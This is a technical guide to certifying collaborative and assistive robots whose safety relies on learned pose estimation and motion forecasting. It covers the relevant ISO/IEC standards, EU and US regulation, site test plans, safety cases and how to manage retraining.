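Under IEC 61496, a manufacturer states the smallest object that a device detects and demonstrates this with test pieces, such as cylinders of a given size and surface. This works for a scanner, which reacts to anything that reflects light. A pose estimator should ignore a cylinder and detect a person, so the test pieces are of little use for assessing it. The parts of the series on vision-based devices cover techniques such as comparing the scene with a reference pattern or measuring depth with two cameras, but they provide no test for locating an elbow under a sleeve or forecasting its position.

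IEC TS 62998-1 is a closer match, because it covers combinations of sensors and sensors for which IEC 61496 has no specific part. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It requires the manufacturer to define what the sensor must detect, in what environment and with what measurement uncertainty. A conformal region could supply part of the evidence on uncertainty if the calibration data represent the declared environment. The specification does not make a network's failure rate easier to measure.

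### Robots outside ISO 10218

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of personal care robots: mobile robots that do household tasks, robots that carry people, and robots that physically assist a person, such as a walking aid for someone who is not a patient. It excludes medical devices. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more widely, so a team should check which edition is current.

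The standard is useful for a learned vision system because it treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard in its own right. A designer can make the decision more reliable, for instance with better sensors, or limit the harm that a wrong decision can cause. In the dressing example, capping the pull on the sleeve limits the harm however poor the forecast is.

Robots that balance need a separate standard because cutting the power to the motors can make them fall on someone. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that actively keep themselves stable, including humanoids, and aims to publish it in 2028. Until then, a manufacturer has to use the general risk assessment method in ISO 12100 and borrow from ISO 10218 where it fits, without assuming that stopping the motors is safe.

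### AI inside a safety function

None of the standards so far describes how to accept a neural network as part of a safety function. The main document on that question is the technical report TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. A forecast in the safety role falls under the first use, and a forecast in the planning role falls under the second.

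ISO/IEC classify AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can apply to it, and classify its uses by their effect on safety. Together, the two classifications give a rough indication of risk. ISO/IEC explain that a model is easier to accept when it reflects a known scientific relationship, and harder to accept when nobody has a scientific model of the behaviour. Human movement is closer to the harder case, because engineers know how far an arm can reach but have no equation for where a worker will reach next.

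The report lists several reasons why testing a learned model is difficult, among them the lack of a specification in advance, the limited coverage of any test, and drift after installation. It then describes measures that can reduce the risk:

- a mechanism that detects a problem and switches to another method, like a runtime monitor with a fallback;
- a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, like SARA shield;
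- redundancy with different kinds of model.

Supervision is the most convincing of these for a robot arm because engineers can verify a shield without understanding the network that plans the movement. But the shield by Thumm and colleagues takes its regions from the learned forecast, so it still depends on a neural network.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot to it. ISO and IEC are drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. A team can use the drafts to prepare questions for an assessor, but the text may change, and a claim of conformity to a draft carries little weight.

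### Certified sensors and learned vision

Some cameras already have certificates for safety functions, but these certificates do not cover learned vision. SICK's safeVisionary2, for example, measures distance from the travel time of light and reaches level c. Safety laser scanners typically reach level d. These devices detect whether something is closer than a set distance, so they do not need to recognise a person, locate the person's elbow or forecast its movement.

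There appears to be no public certificate for a safety function that relies on a learned model of human pose or movement. The failure-rate calculation by Thumm and colleagues comes closest, but it estimates only one quantity, and their prototype lacks the structure that level d requires. An unpublished certificate could exist, so a buyer should ask the vendor for the document itself.

A certificate covers only the function it names. The buyer should check the safety function, the performance level and category, the edition of the standard, and the permitted distances, lighting and clothing. The buyer should also ask whether the network's output can delay or prevent a stop. If a product combines a certified distance sensor with a learned model that reads its data, the certificate may cover only the sensor. The product is then safe only in configurations where the certified part can stop the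 robot on its own.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission listed the new European versions of ISO 10218 under the Directive on 7 September 2026. An integrator who follows them can therefore presume conformity with the Directive for about four and a half months. For robot cells sold after that, the integrator has to check whether the Commission has also listed the standards under the Regulation.

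The Regulation's definition of safety components includes software, and several of its requirements affect learned vision systems. If a control system has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, it must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Such a machine must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how it was developed, tested and validated. For a forecasting network, the file would include much of the evidence on how it performs with different people, clothing, lighting and occlusion.

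Most manufacturers may assess their own machines and declare that they conform. But the Regulation requires products in Part A of its Annex I to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to do this. Part A includes safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

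### Whether a frozen model evolves by itself

A network that keeps learning while the robot works, as in the method by Cui and colleagues, is clearly self-evolving. But most developers would freeze the network before selling the robot, so that the same input always gives the same output. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people who work with the Regulation disagree about whether a frozen network counts.

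The narrow interpretation fits the wording better. The Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after sale, and a frozen network does not evolve. TR 5469 also treats continued learning as a separate problem, because it moves the system away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

The broad interpretation better fits the purpose of outside assessment. The network's behaviour did evolve from data, during the developer's training run. An outside assessor is needed because that behaviour depends on data and is hard to inspect, and both are still true after the network is frozen.

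Some designs fall between the two. Adaptive conformal inference leaves the network unchanged but resizes the safety region after each prediction, depending on whether the region contained the person's actual movement. The robot's safe distance then changes with experience, so the system could count as partially self-evolving even under the narrow interpretation.

The dispute matters less for a camera system sold separately as a protective device. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect people, and these also need a notified body unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standard is likely to do that for a learned pose estimator. The dispute matters most for an integrator that builds the vision system into a robot cell, because an ordinary robot cell is on neither list. An integrator that wants to rely on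 the narrow interpretation should put its reasons in the technical file and ask a notified body for an opinion before the design is final.

### Machinery under the AI Act

The same question now determines whether the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws. For products under Section B laws, such as aircraft, most of the requirements apply through the product's own law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026.

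Only a few of the AI Act's provisions still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the rule that determines what is high-risk. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for such systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until standards for the new requirements exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act.

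An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must also undergo third-party assessment. The 2026 regulation clarifies what counts as a safety component, and its distinction closely matches the one between the planning role and the safety role. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, convenience or automation, does not count, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever the provider calls it.

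Software that predicts a worker's movement only to help a robot arm steer around them is not a safety component. It becomes one if the worker's protection starts to depend on it, for instance because somebody shrinks the safety scanner's protective field.

Whether a robot cell meets the condition on third-party assessment can depend on the dispute over frozen networks. Suppose an integrator builds a frozen forecasting network into the cell's safety function. Under the broad interpretation, the cell needs a notified body and the network is high-risk AI. Under the narrow one, the integrator can assess the cell itself, and the network probably isn't high-risk, so the new AI requirements would not apply. That is an odd result for a component that protects people from injury, and the Commission has good reason to define the term.

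These dates matter for a team that is planning a product:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products in Section A |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery; the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to products in Section A |

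A robot cell sold in 2027 has to meet the Machinery Regulation but not yet the additional AI requirements. The 2026 regulation lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery if they first set up a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission.

### Medical robots in the EU

Medical devices stay in Section A, so the AI Act's requirements will apply to them directly, together with the Medical Device Regulation. To reduce the overlap, the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it must publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining the two.

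Under the EU AI Act, whether a medical device's AI is high-risk also depends on third-party assessment. The Medical Device Regulation classes devices by risk and requires a notified body to assess those in class IIa or above. A powered exoskeleton for rehabilitation would usually be in class IIa or higher, so AI that serves as its safety component would be high-risk. A simple powered dressing aid might be in class I, where manufacturers mostly assess their own devices. Its AI would then not be high-risk under this rule, even if the aid pulls on a paralysed arm. The device must still meet the safety requirements for medical devices, and those for machinery where they are more specific.

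A manufacturer of a high-risk device needs an assessor qualified for AI. For 18 months, the 2026 regulation lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply. After that, a body needs a designation under the AI Act, so manufacturers should ask early whether theirs has applied for one.

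A model of device lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the new rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid changes, including some that would make a device safer, such as retraining its pose estimator on wheelchair users.

Finding out whether a network works less well for people with a particular impairment can require health data, which EU privacy law protects strictly. Under the 2026 regulation, providers of high-risk AI may process such data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. They have to secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. A developer who trained a network on synthetic wheelchair users, as Huang and colleagues did, could use this exception to test it on data from real wheelchair users.

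### The United States

ANSI describes ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 as the updated American national standard for industrial robot safety. Its parts on robots and on applications incorporate updates from ISO 10218, and its third part covers the use of robot cells. This guidance for users is helpful because they move the cameras, change the lighting and give workers new clothing.

R15.06 is voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as the requirement to guard machines, and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. An industry standard can help show that a hazard was recognised and that a feasible remedy existed. An employer who replaces a scanner with a forecast against the advice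 of R15.06 would find it hard to argue that the risk could not have been known.

OSHA does not approve robots before companies sell them, and federal workplace law does not require an outside body, like the EU's notified bodies, to assess a learned vision system before a factory installs it. Customers and insurers may still demand an assessment, and the integrator can be sued if someone is injured.

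The rules for assistive robots again depend on their purpose. The FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or alleviate a disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. Powered exoskeletons that help people with paralysed or weakened legs to walk are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Their makers must provide clinical testing, software validation and a training programme for users.

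Dressing and feeding aids fall under a much lighter rule. The FDA places them in class I, as daily activity assist devices, and generally exempts them from review before sale. But the rule describes adapted utensils, and the exemption ends when a device uses a fundamentally different technology from those already on the market. A robot that forecasts a patient's arm movement from camera images works very differently from an aid such as a long-handled shoehorn, so its developer should ask the FDA for a classification before assuming the exemption applies.

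## Testing on site, arguing the case and handling changes

ISO 13849-1 sets no pass criteria for a neural network, so a team that installs one must write its own before deciding whether the robot may start work. In a cell where an arm hands parts to a worker at a bench, for example, a certified laser scanner can slow the arm to a speed at which contact is harmless whenever someone comes near, and the network's predictions only help the arm steer around the worker. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021), a test protocol for cells with 3D sensors, also recommends designing the cell so that the robot keeps its distance from people without predictions, and using predictions only to make its movement smoother.

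### Writing down the operating conditions

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test, so the team has to define those conditions before testing. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learned components, starts from such a description. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) also requires the finished system to check that the conditions still hold. In one of its examples, a car's pedestrian detector works only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

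For the handover cell, the list could look like this:

| Condition | Permitted | How the cell enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | One standing adult at the bench | Scanner looks for a second person |
| Clothing | Overalls or T-shirt, with or without gloves | Dress rule at the entrance |
| Light | 300 to 1,000 lux, tested at three levels | Light sensor and a blind on the window |
| Tasks | Six listed tasks, including picking up a dropped part | Arm switched off for any other work |
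| Cameras | Two, turned by less than 0.1 degrees since calibration | Fixed marks on the bench |

Each condition the robot is permitted to work in adds to the testing needed. Six tasks, four kinds of clothing and three light levels make 72 combinations, so a test with 3,000 movements has about 42 for each. Even with no failures in those 42, the true failure rate for that combination could be almost 7% at 95% confidence. Allowing three camera positions would leave about 14 movements per combination and raise this upper bound to 19%. Fitting a blind to keep out low sun is cheaper than testing low sun with every kind of clothing.

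### Reference measurements and test people

The robot's forecasts share its cameras' errors, so the site test needs an independent reference. COVR's *Test Safety Related Sensor System* (2020) calls for a speed reference one class more precise than the system under test. Motion capture is the obvious reference for positions, and COVR's *Test Prevention of Spatial Overreaching for the Subject (Robot in Control)* (2021) uses it to measure how far a rehabilitation robot moves a person's limb. In the handover cell, markers can go on gloves, a cap and cuffs over normal sleeves, so people can keep their work clothes on. The team should repeat some trials without markers, in case the markers make the joints easier for the pose estimator to find.

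A high-speed camera above a grid on the floor is a cheaper reference, but it exaggerates distances because the hand and the gripper are closer to the camera than the grid is. If the camera is 3 metres above the floor and the hand and gripper are 1 metre above it, a gap that covers 60 centimetres of the grid is really 40 centimetres.

Nobody in the test data should appear in the training or calibration data. Hawkins and colleagues also want the test data hidden from the developers, because a developer who learns that the system fails on people in yellow raincoats can add pictures of yellow raincoats until that case passes, while other reflective clothing still causes failures.

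Scripted movements give a known number of trials for each condition, but they miss movements that nobody thought to script. A shadow deployment can catch some of these by running the new software in the real cell and logging its forecasts while the existing system stays in control. The arm does not act on the new forecasts during this stage, so the team still has to watch how workers respond to its new paths after release.

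### Dangerous trials without a person at risk

To test a collision course, COVR replaces the worker with a mannequin on a wheeled platform. Testers push it towards the moving arm at speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 metres per second. They run each case ten times, and every run must end with the arm and the mannequin farther apart than a precalculated distance.

In COVR's worked example, the arm moved at 1.2 metres per second, the mannequin at 1.6, and the required distance was 0.40 metres. Six of the ten runs passed, and in the other four the arm stopped 0.35 to 0.38 metres from the mannequin. COVR attributes the failures to slow scanning and a long stopping time. But the arm stopped faster than assumed in the calculation in all ten runs, so the stopping time alone cannot explain them. COVR also notes that it is hard for testers to push a mannequin at exactly the same speed each time.

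Ten repetitions are too few to establish reliability. A cell that fails one run in ten still has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

A mannequin can fairly test a laser scanner, but it tests a forecast poorly because it rolls along without moving its legs. To test the forecast on fast movement, a volunteer can lunge at the real bench while the arm is stationary and powered off. The software then calculates how the arm would have moved and how close it would have come to the volunteer. For hand-guided robots, COVR's *Test robot to maintain safe distance from the operator* replaces the person's limb with an instrumented artificial one attached to the robot.

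The plan should include difficult cases. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) describes an operator who suddenly reaches in for a part that the gripper dropped. COVR's protocol for 3D sensors adds a worker carrying a stick too thin for the sensor to detect, and one who extends an arm while their body hides it from the sensor. COVR expects the hidden-arm test to fail unless the safety margin is greatly oversized. The test is still worth running because, if it fails, the team knows to add a sensor or exclude the condition.

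### A sample plan for the handover cell

The numbers below are illustrative. The team fixes them, with the pass criteria, before the first trial.

| Test | Trials | Pass criterion | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted work by 30 people, 100 movements each | 3,000 | At most 3 movements in which a hand, elbow or head leaves its forecast region on the robot's side | 0.26% of movements |
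| Deliberate faults: covered lens, glare, turned camera, frozen picture, second person | 60 per fault | Robot stops using the forecast every time | 4.9% for each fault |
| Mannequin lunges from four directions, with the planner told to drive at the mannequin | 60 per direction | Arm slows to its contact speed every time before the mannequin reaches it | 4.9% for each direction |
| Shadow operation | 160 hours | No case in which the forecast alone would have allowed a hard contact | 0.019 per hour |

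The limit of three failures is based on the consequences of a failure. If the worker makes 60 movements an hour, a 0.26% failure rate means about one wrong forecast every six and a half hours. Since the scanner protects the worker, each wrong forecast causes at most a needless slowdown or a gentle contact. If the team raises the limit to five after seeing five failures, it has to repeat the test with new people.

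The 0.26% figure assumes that movements are independent, but movements by the same person are not. The number of people therefore matters as well as the number of movements. Testing 30 people is just above the earlier minimum of 29 for finding a problem that affects one worker in ten. If all three failures come from one person, the team should examine that person's movements before accepting the result.

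This plan supports using the forecast for planning but not in a safety role, because 0.019 dangerous failures per hour is about 19,000 times the limit for performance level d. The scanner's failure rate comes from its certificate, and the mannequin trials show only that the team installed it correctly.

A safety system can work in a factory without being certified. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network used 3D sensor data to estimate whether anything had entered a stop zone or a slow-down zone around a robot. It intervened repeatedly as workers loaded and unloaded the cell. The paper describes it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

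### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given place. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. AMLAS builds the part of the argument that concerns the machine-learned component, in six stages:

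| Stage | Work for a forecasting network |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the cell's safety requirements depend on the forecast |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable ones, such as "the region contains the wrist at every permitted light level" |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and final verification |
| 4. Model learning | Train several candidates, choose one and record the reasons |
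| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network independently of its developers |
| 6. Deployment | Install it, test the whole system and plan a response to each expected error |

Each stage ends with a written part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence in total. AMLAS mainly addresses networks that learn from labelled examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method for planners that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example.

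Scoping saves the most work in the handover cell. Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements for a learned component when a conventional one provides redundancy. Because the scanner protects the worker, the main safety requirement left for the forecast is that it must never delay the slowdown. The argument for the whole cell could then be:

**Claim:** the arm does not injure anyone who does the listed tasks under the listed conditions.

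1. The scanner slows the arm before anyone can reach it. *Evidence:* the scanner's certificate, measured stopping distances and the mannequin trials.
2. Contact at the reduced speed does not injure. *Evidence:* force and pressure measurements on the finished cell.
3. The forecast cannot delay the slowdown. *Evidence:* a separate route from the scanner to the motors, and the trials in which the planner drives at the mannequin.
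4. The cell stays as the team tested it. *Evidence:* locked scanner settings, daily checks and change records. **This is the weakest link.**

The team can measure the first three before release, but the fourth depends on what people do later. Shrinking the scanner's field would violate it, for example, but a daily comparison with the approved settings would catch that change.

If the forecast set the separation distance instead, the first claim would depend on all six AMLAS stages. Verification would then be the weakest stage, because the tests cannot demonstrate the required failure rate.

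### The objection that safety cases invite bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to starting from that aim. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she holds that someone can always argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence for it, a tendency called confirmation bias. In the handover cell, a team might discard the data from the worker who caused all three failures because he "did not follow the script".

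Both sides of the debate over safety cases cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson reports that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins quotes the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. His finding gives little reason to reject well-made safety cases, but it does show that people can mistake a worthless one for a safeguard.

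Leveson's alternative is a prescribed process. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that this avoids confirmation bias because developers no longer select what to show the regulator. In the same thread, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it.

Prescribed tests leave a team fewer choices, and so less room to favour its own system. COVR's protocol, for example, fixes the range of speeds, the number of repetitions and the pass criterion. No standard prescribes tests for a forecasting network, so the team has to choose the people, conditions and limits itself. Bias can affect those choices whether or not the team writes a safety case. Using prescribed tests for the scanner and a safety case for the rest is therefore more realistic than abandoning safety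 cases.

Supporters of safety cases answer the objection by making the search for doubts part of the method. Hawkins asks developers to challenge each claim as they write it. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of the arm reaching a worker at full speed. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the fact that nobody tested the scanner with a dirty window. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls such doubts defeaters and advocates a documented search for them. It also describes an optional countercase, which is a full argument that the system is unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a case under this method is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

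*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters on real systems. These reports show that the technique is practical, but not that it prevents accidents. According to research cited in Hobbs (2015), *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, an untainted safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are all at York, where much of the method originated, accept that bias is a credible risk. They also call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too.

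A sensible precaution for the handover cell is to have someone outside the project, with full access to the test data, write the countercase. The countercase should start with the fourth claim and describe how the cell could injure someone a year after release.

### Logs, incidents and drift alarms

The logs should record the estimated joints, forecasts, regions, monitor scores, scanner signals and motor commands, with timestamps from one clock, so that an investigator can replay any moment. For 13 joints and ten future time steps, the positions alone take about 1.2 gigabytes per eight-hour shift. Video takes far more space and raises privacy concerns, so the system can hold only the last 30 seconds and save them only after a contact, a manual stop, a monitor alarm or a slowdown that was not expected from the forecast.

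AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour. The team starts it before release by listing the errors it expects the network to make and how the system should respond to each. An incident that matches an expected error tests the planned response. An unexpected one is more serious because the hazard analysis missed something, and the team should add it to the safety case as a new defeater. In the review, the team has to identify which claim the incident contradicts. A hard contact contradicts the first or second claim, and the cell should stay shut until the team knows which.

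Unforeseen slowdowns also help measure drift, because the scanner does not share the cameras' errors. Suppose the forecast missed 24 slowdowns during the four weeks of shadow operation, an average of six a week. By chance alone, a week with 14 or more would occur about once in five years, so the team can set an alarm at 14 a week.

After a drift alarm, the forecast stays off until someone has found the cause and repeated the relevant tests. The arm can keep running at a lower speed, relying on the scanner, if the first three claims still hold. Operation should end if nobody can rule out that the cause also affects the scanner, the brakes or the force limits. A cell whose forecast has a safety role has to stop at every drift alarm.

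### Changes that void the calibration

A conformal threshold applies only to the network and cameras that produced the calibration scores. In the earlier calibration example, the region for a moving wrist had a radius of 108 millimetres. Suppose that network's typical error was 60 millimetres, and a retrained network has a typical error of 50 millimetres but predicts a standard deviation of 20 millimetres instead of 40. The old threshold would then give a radius of 54 millimetres, barely more than the typical error, so the wrist would fall outside the region more often even though the new network is more accurate.

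Hawkins and colleagues require the whole deployment stage again for every update. For the handover cell, the tests depend on the change:

| Change | What no longer applies | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained forecasting network | Thresholds and monitor settings | Calibration, scripted work, faults |
| New pose model | The same, plus the errors and delay in the forecast's input | The same, plus timing |
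| New or moved camera | The same, plus the camera geometry | The same, plus joint positions against motion capture at every light level |
| New computer or graphics driver | Measured delay | Timing, frozen picture, a sample of scripted work |
| Faster arm or new program | Stopping distances and people's reactions | Mannequin trials, force measurements, supervised operation |
| New task, clothing or group of workers | Written operating conditions | Scripted work under the new condition |
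| Different scanner field | The first claim | Full validation of the safety function |

The mannequin trials remain valid after a vision software update, provided that the update does not alter the signal path from the scanner to the motors. This is a practical advantage of using the forecast only for planning.

### When retraining is worth the tests

Further training on camera poses reduced the error of Bermuth and colleagues' network by 23 millimetres for predictions 0.4 seconds ahead. Before the first release, retraining on site data for a similar gain adds little work beyond making the recordings, because the team has to run all the tests anyway. After release, retraining means repeating the scripted work and fault tests, which take roughly 40 hours of cell time, or one working week.

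Retraining also reduces the number of people available for independent testing. If recordings of 30 test participants go into the next training set, those people can no longer be used to test the retrained model. At that rate, a plant with 90 suitable workers has no new participants left after three rounds.

When the predictions are used for planning, a 23-millimetre improvement in accuracy lets the robot move somewhat more smoothly and slow down less often. When they are used for safety, the same improvement would reduce the 1.05-metre separation distance from the earlier example by about 2% at best, and the team would have to start collecting failure-rate evidence again. The sensible default is therefore to retrain once before release, freeze the network, and combine later updates with a camera or pose model change that requires the same tests anyway.

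An earlier update is justified if the same failure keeps appearing in the log. For example, if one worker causes half of the unforeseen slowdowns, training on more people who move similarly can justify a week of tests, even if the average error hardly changes.
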